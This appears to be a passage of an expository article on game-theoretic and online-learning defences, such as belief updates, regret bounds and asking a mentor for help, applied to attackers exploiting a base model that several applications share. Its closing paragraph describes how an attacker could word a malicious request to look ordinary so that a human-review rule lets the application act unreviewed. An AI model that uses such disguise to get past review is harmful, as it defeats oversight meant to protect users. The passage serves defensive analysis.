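| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the address belongs to an attacker. Before the change, an attacker's traffic is three times as likely as a client's to cause a medium-priority alert, so such an alert raises the estimate to 25%. After the change, an attacker's traffic is only a third as likely as a client's to cause one, so the same alert should lower the estimate to under 4%. A defender still using the old table would raise it to 25% instead.

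With a single server and correct probabilities, the defender's best response is to restore the server when the belief reaches a certain threshold. The attacker can calculate the belief too, and its best response to this strategy is to attack only while the belief is below a threshold of its own. An attacker may therefore wait for suspicion to fade, so a period without attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

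With many servers, an equilibrium still exists but is generally intractable to compute. An equilibrium also assumes both players have the right model of the game. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, acknowledges that its first four papers assume a perfect model of the infrastructure.

Hammar and colleagues instead give each player a list of conjectures about the game, all of which may be wrong. After every step, the player raises the probability of the conjectures that predicted the latest observation well. It then draws one conjecture, simulates the next few steps as if it were true, and takes the action with the best simulated result.

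They prove that the probabilities eventually concentrate on the conjectures that best fit the observations. For the parameters of the game, though, this holds only if those parameters stop changing. They also bound how far the resulting strategy can be from the best response. If the player's existing estimate of its costs is wrong by at most $e$, the new strategy falls short by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}\,e,$$

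where $\ell$ is the number of steps simulated and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of $e$ falls below 1 only at 29 steps. The amount of computation grows exponentially with $\ell$, and the bound assumes that the conjecture predicts all of those steps correctly.

The experiments used measurements from a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. The defender took 5 steps to learn whether the attacker was planning one step ahead or two. It took 18 steps to learn whether the network had 12 clients or 9, which matters because clients set off false alarms. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities never settled.

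The method takes longer to converge when there are more conjectures. It took about 7 minutes with two conjectures about how far ahead the attacker plans, and 137 minutes with eight. An older method called fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes, and a standard algorithm for computing the equilibrium did not converge. Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods aren't directly comparable, because they look for different kinds of solution under different assumptions.

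The test with the alert table compared the method with two settings of Snort, a widely used program that blocks suspicious traffic. The method ranked in the top two of the three both at blocking attackers and at letting clients through, and it adapted to the change at step 50. But the defender's list of conjectures contained only the old and new alert tables, so the method only had to recognise a change that had already been described to it. The attacker also attacked at every step and never adapted.

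A shared base model makes exploits easier to detect because the provider can combine reports from several applications. Suppose each of the ten applications independently reports suspicious behaviour in 5% of healthy months and 30% of exploited ones. If the provider initially puts the probability of an open exploit at 2.2%, one report from a lone application raises it to 12%. Three reports out of ten, the average for an exploited month, raise it to 36%, and five raise it to 97%. But by then the ten applications have already lost 5 between them.

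The attacker in Hammar and colleagues' game compromises servers one at a time, as happens with the nodes in Nguyen and colleagues' network, so a modeller would have to replace the transition rules here too to represent a shared exploit.

### Learning from losses

A defender could also do without a model and learn from results. The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between what the defender actually lost and what the best fixed strategy would have lost against the same attacks. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, two players meet for $T$ rounds, and the table of losses can be different in every round. Let $L_t(x)$ be the average loss that a mixed strategy $x$ would bring the defender in round $t$, given the attacker's strategy in that round. If the defender actually plays $x_t$, the regret is

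$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x).$$

In the two-site game, suppose the attacker strikes A 30 times and B 70 times over 100 rounds. A defender who always guarded A would have lost 70, and one who always guarded B would have lost 120. A defender who lost 85 has a regret of 15.

Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, regardless of how the attacker behaves or how the game changes. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The algorithm requires the defender to learn, after each round, how much every available action would have lost.

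A defender can have no regret and still do badly, because the best fixed strategy may be poor. If the attacker strikes only A for 50 rounds and then only B for 50, the best fixed strategy is to guard A throughout, which loses 50. A defender who switched from A to B after round 50 would have lost nothing.

So Zhang and colleagues also compare the actual loss with the sum of the values of each round's game, which is what the defender would lose if both sides always played the current equilibrium. They call the gap dynamic Nash equilibrium regret. When both players use the algorithm, it is at most of the order of

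$$\min\left\{\sqrt{(1+V_T)(1+P_T)} + P_T,\; 1 + W_T\right\},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. All three terms measure how much the game changes:

- $V_T$ takes the largest change in any entry of the table from one round to the next, squares it, and adds up these squares.
- $P_T$ adds up how far the equilibrium strategies move between rounds.
- $W_T$ adds up how far each round's table is from the average table over all rounds.

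If the game never changes, all three quantities are zero and the bound hardly grows with the number of rounds. If the game keeps changing substantially, all three grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound allows a large loss in every round. Zhang and colleagues say that no meaningful guarantee of this kind is possible when the game changes drastically.

To apply the bound to a base model, suppose one entry in the table abruptly rises from 0 to 1, the largest loss allowed, and stays there. Then $V_T$ is 1 and $P_T$ is at most 4, so the first expression is at most about 7, which is negligible over a million rounds. But the largest monthly loss in the ten-application game is 5, so the bound, scaled to match, would allow an excess loss of about 36, several times the expected loss of the whole game. The bound is correct, but it is useful only for games that last much longer than ten months.

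Their experiment was on that larger scale, with two players using the algorithm for two million rounds of a game with two actions each. The equilibrium flipped every round during four bursts of 2,828 rounds each. In the remaining 99.4% of rounds, it stayed the same while the payoffs varied slightly. The algorithm combines several simpler learners that adjust at different speeds. On each of three measures, it performed about as well as the best single learner or better, while learners tuned for one measure did worse on the others.

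The algorithm needs little computation per round, but two million rounds would take almost four years at one a minute. A filter that screens thousands of requests an hour could play that many, but a defender who decides once a month what to guard could not. A real attacker also would not agree to use the same algorithm, which leaves only the weaker $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee. In the model, the rounds are also separate, so an exploit found today gives the attacker no advantage tomorrow.

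*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) extends this kind of learning to stochastic games, where such advantages exist. If the environment is stationary, the method's regret grows with the square root of the number of games played. To cope with unknown changes, the method repeatedly restarts learning, which discards what still applies along with what is outdated.

Bounds for changing environments usually depend on a variation budget, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over the whole period. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) gives a typical bound for the problem of dividing limited attention among many systems that change by themselves. Over $T$ rounds with total change $V$, regret against the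 best strategy for each moment grows roughly as $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, or $(V/T)^{1/3}$ per round. An average change of only 0.001 per round thus gives an average regret of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

A better algorithm can't eliminate the losses from sudden, unpredictable changes. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) shows this for bidders whose rivals suddenly bid higher at an unknown time. A bidder can bid low and take a large loss when the jump comes, or bid high and pay a little extra in every round until then. The paper proves that, with enough such jumps, no strategy avoids both costs. A defender who doesn't know when someone will break a base model has much the same choice between paying for precautions every month and taking the full loss when the exploit arrives.

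### When the first loss hits every application

Defenders can learn from losses only if the losses are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. Suppose ten applications run on ten separate base models, each with a 2.2% chance per month that an attacker finds an exploit. An attacker will find one about every four and a half months, causing a loss of 0.5 for each month it stays open, and the other nine developers can learn from it. If all ten applications share one base model with the same 2.2% chance, the average loss is the same, but an attacker finds an exploit only about every 45 months, and the loss is 5 per month. The defender gets a tenth as many chances to learn, and the first exploit affects all ten applications, so no developer can learn from it before being harmed.

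Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and rely on every mistake being recoverable. In their own model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the learner's objective is the product of these chances rather than their sum. A learner with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds.

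One proof shows that, in general, any algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for an algorithm to learn in an ordinary setting with no catastrophes. As the number of rounds grows, the learner can then ask less and less often while its regret, which here concerns the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a rule under which the learner acts alone if the current situation is close to one the mentor has already dealt with, and otherwise asks.

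For an application, the mentor could be a security team that reviews unusual requests before the software acts on them. This would help with mistakes that look unfamiliar. But an attacker can word a malicious request to resemble thousands of harmless ones, and the rule would then let the application act without review. Even if the team does review the request, it may not recognise a new exploit.
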